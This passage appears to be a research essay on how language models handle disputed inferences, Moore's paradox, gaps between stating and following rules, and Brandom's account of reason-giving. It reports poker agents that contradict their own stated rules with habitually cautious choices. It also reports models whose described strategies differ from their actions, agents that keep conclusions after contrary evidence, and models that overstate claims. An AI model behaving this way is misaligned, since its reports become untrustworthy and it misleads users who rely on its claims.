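"Not p, or q" is therefore enough to make "if p, then q" true. The reverse follows from modus ponens, since a true conditional with a true "if" part must have a true "then" part. The two claims are therefore equivalent, as the textbook theory says. Anyone who thinks that "if" means more than this has to restrict exportation, restrict modus ponens, or deny the step in line 2.

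McGee restricted modus ponens. Robert Stalnaker's theory, a version of the popular rival to McGee's view, keeps modus ponens and gives up exportation. McGee objected that Stalnaker's theory makes true the strange claim that if Ronald Reagan had lost the election, then if a Republican had won, Reagan would have won. The possibility where Reagan loses that is most like the real election is one where he comes second to the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and the smallest change from there that gives a Republican victory is for Reagan to win.

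Philosophers still disagree about the example. Mandelkern (2020), in *A counterexample to modus ponenses*, describes the common reply that the pattern is safe for anyone who fully accepts the premises. For example, once the Warriors have been knocked out, the Celtics certainly will win if the Lakers don't. Mandelkern argues that this reply fails for conditionals with "would". Lo Guercio and Rubin (2024), in *Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, defend modus ponens and attribute people's rejection of the inference to two factors unrelated to validity.

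Even the textbook theory may not remove the difficulty. *From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* argues that a slightly modified version of the election story has the same structure as Kyburg's lottery.

None of this does much to justify the models' answers, because the question was about likelihood. With the odds above, the second premise is likely and the conclusion isn't, however logicians classify the pattern.

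### Textbook logic or everyday judgment?

In October 2026, Ozeki and colleagues at Keio University tested whether language models follow textbook logic or everyday judgment when the two disagree. They wrote 20 problems for each of ten inference patterns and gave all 200 to four open reasoning models and three other open models. For each problem, the models judged whether one statement follows from another by answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

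The reasoning models made no mistakes on the four patterns where the two standards agree. The table shows the other six patterns. Its last two columns give the percentage of answers that matched the everyday standard, and the models in the last column were prompted to reason step by step.

| Example | Textbook logic | Everyday standard | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 does not equal 5, so if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside | Follows | Doesn't follow | 1.3% | 40.0% |
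| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | Follows | Doesn't follow | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Doesn't follow | Follows | 36.3% | 80.0% |
| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining | Doesn't follow | Follows | 58.8% | 96.7% |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take the train | Doesn't follow | Follows | 16.3% | 38.3% |
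| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | Doesn't follow | Follows | 2.5% | 41.7% |

The first row shows a vacuous conditional, which is true under the textbook theory just because its "if" part is false. In one such problem, a Qwen3 reasoning model had to decide whether "the Eiffel Tower is not in London" implies "if the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece". It rewrote the conditional as "not p, or q" and answered yes. The model stated the textbook theory and applied it, rather than just giving the answer the theory predicts.

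Training models to reason seems to shift them towards the textbook standard. Two of the reasoning models each share a base model with a non-reasoning model. Across the six disputed patterns, the reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 matched the everyday standard 31% of the time, and the non-reasoning version matched it 46% of the time. For Qwen3, the figures were 28% and 59%.

Whether the textbook answers are errors depends partly on the question. "Does B follow from A?" sounds like a logic exam question, so a textbook answer may be reasonable. When Ozeki and colleagues asked for everyday judgments instead, the reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 matched the everyday standard 75% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B rose from 9% to 49%. When they asked for strict formal logic, six of the seven models matched the everyday standard at most 8% of the time. The models can therefore switch standards to some extent,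 which suggests that their default answers depend more on which standard they apply than on an inability to apply the everyday one.

The everyday standard also needs better support. Ozeki and colleagues based it on well-known examples from logic, philosophy and linguistics, not on a survey, and they leave checking individual problems against people's judgments to future work. The last two rows of the table are the most doubtful. Someone who says "it might be raining" usually suggests that it might not be, but can add "in fact, it is" without contradiction. By either standard, then, a model can defensibly deny that "it might not be raining" follows from "it might be raining".

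Vacuous conditionals are the best candidates for real errors. The example about 2 + 2 is a poor one, because 2 + 2 cannot equal 5 and the conditional is therefore also true under the most popular rival theory. A better example is "It is not raining; therefore, if it is raining, the ground is dry." This inference is valid in the textbook theory, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The "if" part of the Eiffel Tower problem is also false but possible, so the Qwen3 model's answer there is a mistake unless the user wants textbook logic.

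If reasoning models applied the textbook theory consistently, they would also have to accept the inference about the soaked match. The Keio test didn't include that pattern. Asking the same models about both patterns would be a simple check, because a model that accepted only one would not be applying the theory consistently.

Researchers can collect people's judgments directly. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) compared human ratings of conditionals with those of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" is probably true, but it sounds odd because the socks have nothing to do with the TV. Probability and relevance both affected the models' ratings, though less systematically than they affected people's.

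### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without our knowing. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who sincerely assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence denies the belief that the first half conveys. Explaining the oddity therefore requires considering what the speaker is doing as well as the logic of the sentence.

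Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models do this. Eleven were open models with up to 36 billion parameters, and the twelfth was Claude Haiku 5.5. The models read sentences that a woman called Robin had sincerely said, and judged whether the sentences made sense. Overall, the models, like people, found Moore's kind of sentence worse than an ordinary one but better than a plain contradiction such as "The side gate is closed, but it isn't".

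Rewording the sentences made little difference in most cases, but changing the situation made a large one, so the models were not just reacting to familiar words. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, and Robin adds "but I don't believe that". The oddity disappears because Robin isn't asserting that the gate is closed. With reasoning on, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence in the same setting.

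Zheng and colleagues then tested whether these judgments came from reasoning about the speaker. They described 12 situations to each model and had it rate how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences, including Moore's. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and had it rate how likely each situation was. A listener who reasons about speakers should consider only situations in which a speaker would say the sentence.

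The two sets of ratings often conflicted. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but is too frightened to believe it. When predicting what Robin would say, most of the models favoured "the walkway is *not* safe" and ruled out Moore's sentence. But when given Moore's sentence, they rated it plausible that Robin was in this situation. With reasoning on, the models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations as hearers that they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family.

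These figures probably exaggerate the conflict. Zheng and colleagues treated a sentence as ruled out if its probability fell below a cut-off, which was between 4% and 15% depending on the model. Suppose a speaker would utter Moore's sentence 3% of the time in the walkway situation and 0.5% of the time in each of the other 11. All 12 situations would then count as ruled out. But if the situations are equally common, a listener who hears the sentence should give the walkway a probability of

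0.03 / (0.03 + 11 × 0.005) ≈ 0.35.

This listener would reason perfectly about the speaker, but the test would still record a conflict. The cut-off is there because the models gave small ratings even to sentences that Robin would clearly never say, but it can't distinguish those ratings from ones that reflect a model's real estimate of a small probability.

The models' written reasoning is better evidence that they rely on a remembered rule. Zheng and colleagues had another model sort 1,741 chains of thought by their main steps. When the sentence came without context, 70% of the chains included a mention of Moore's paradox, or a statement that sincere assertion implies belief, followed by a rejection of the sentence. Claude Haiku 5.5 cited the rule every time in the walkway situation. In about half of those cases it rejected the sentence because of the rule, although Zheng and colleagues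 consider the sentence acceptable there. None of the chains included a step working out what Robin could assert from Robin's own evidence and beliefs.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought may leave out what produced the answer. The remembered rule is also about speakers, so the models that use it take some account of the speaker. A philosopher who has studied the paradox might well use the same shortcut, but we would expect them to notice when it doesn't apply.

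### Stating a rule and following it

If a model can recite a rule without applying it properly, its explanations are a poor guide to its behaviour. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then failed to write lines that did. It seemed to recognise that its own lines didn't rhyme.

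Seven models, all since replaced, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% each of the tasks that involved producing an example and those that involved editing one. The models got just over a quarter of the questions about recognising examples wrong. The published failure rate for these questions is 55% because it is doubled so that random guessing scores 100%. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model among the seven, did no better overall than the others.

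Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who can define a concept correctly can also use it. This seems to overestimate people. Many students can define iambic pentameter but can't write a line of it, and the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something. The models are unusual in how often they define a concept correctly but fail to use it on simple tasks.

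A model can also misapply a rule immediately after stating it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), poker-playing agents wrote down a rule for when to fold, call or raise, along with the numbers it needed. The rule was to raise if the chance of winning exceeded the price of staying in by more than 0.05, so an agent with a chance of 0.33 and a price of 0.25 should raise. In about a third of the errors, the agent had the right rule and plausible numbers but announced a decision that didn't follow from them, often after describing its hand as "marginal" or "weak". These mistakes consistently favoured caution, so they look more like a habit than random slips.

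Long inputs cause a different kind of failure. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a procedure for checking whether all the numbers in a list are positive: assume that they are, read from left to right, and change the answer if one isn't. The instructions helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew. Kripke's sceptic would say that the model's answers on short lists didn't settle which rule it was following. Stating the rule in the prompt didn't settle this either.

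A model can also describe a correct strategy without following it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compared the strategies that models described with the ones they carried out in a simulated market. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but almost never carried one out. In one setting, GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried one out in 25.9%, and the paper concludes that the gap between description and action had closed. But its table shows that GPT-5-mini described the correct strategy and didn't follow it in 14.8% of cases. Since the totals match, it must also have carried out the correct strategy without describing it in another 14.8%.

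Newer agents seem to follow their own plans more reliably. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), agents planned and ran simulated laboratory experiments. They earned 87% of the available marks on decisions stated in full in their plans, and 62% on decisions missing from the plans. They lost marks on 11 of the fully stated decisions, but they carried out 9 of those as planned and made mistakes later, when interpreting the results or writing the report.

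When the rule is an exact procedure, a simple remedy is to have the model write it as a program and let a computer run it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends. This won't help with a rule such as "don't assert what you don't believe", which no program can apply without judging the situation.

### Do models take part in giving reasons?

According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, an inference is correct or incorrect because of the norms of a community whose members ask one another for reasons. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) explains this through two statuses, commitment and entitlement. People who claim that a figure is rectangular are *committed* to its being polygonal, even if they have not thought about it. People who see a red sky in the morning are *entitled* to predict a storm, but they may lose that entitlement if the barometer is rising. Community members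 keep track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

On this view, reacting reliably to the world is not enough for meaning. *Articulating Reasons*, a London Review of Books review of one of Brandom's books, gives the examples of a parrot and a thermostat, whose responses play no part in any inference. Language models are a harder case because what they write can serve as a premise for what they write next.

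*There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni, 2025) argues that an AI system can count as a rational agent if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, however complex its network is. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) also argues that language models suit Brandom's theory, which explains meaning through the links between sentences rather than through reference to the world. It treats training that rewards the answers people prefer as a source of norms, but accepts that Brandom's theory fits poorly with how models process language internally.

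Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, takes the opposite view. He argues that a model produces sentences, but people decide whether they are correct and answer for the consequences. To undertake a commitment, a speaker must be open to challenge and sanction, and must bear the consequences of losing an entitlement. Fenoglio regards this as a position in a community rather than an ability, so evidence about a model's behaviour could never show that the model holds that position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give it to an AI system.

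This means that testing can't refute Fenoglio's claim, but a model's logical errors can't support it either. A better objection is that models already do some of the scorekeeping. In many experiments on inference patterns, one model grades another's answers, and no person checks most of the grades. Fenoglio could reply that the grades count only because researchers accept them. But a junior examiner's marks also count only because the university accepts them, and the examiner is still taking part. The more important difference between the examiner and the model is that the university can hold the examiner responsible.

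Sparrow et al. (2025) make responsibility the central issue in *The Testimony Gap*. They argue that assertion is an action and that only moral agents can give and evaluate reasons, so if machines can't be responsible for what they do, they can't give reasons either. Even if this is right, a model's output could still be evidence, just as a thermometer reading is evidence even though nobody holds the thermometer responsible for it.

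Part of the dispute can be tested. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, treated a short answer from Claude Sonnet about banning AI companions as a set of commitments, then introduced a finding that conflicted with one of the answer's premises. Claude stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but according to Muhammad it didn't clearly take back what it had said. Because this was one answer from one model, a larger test could count how often a model withdraws both a refuted claim and everything it inferred from that claim. This would also help explain why research agents so often keep a conclusion after the evidence contradicts it.

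Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, suggests that the disagreement comes more from rival philosophical frameworks than from facts about the models. In any framework, if a model writes that a question is settled when it isn't, readers may use that claim as a premise and carry the error into their own conclusions. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's terms to describe claims like this, which a model words more strongly than its evidence allows.
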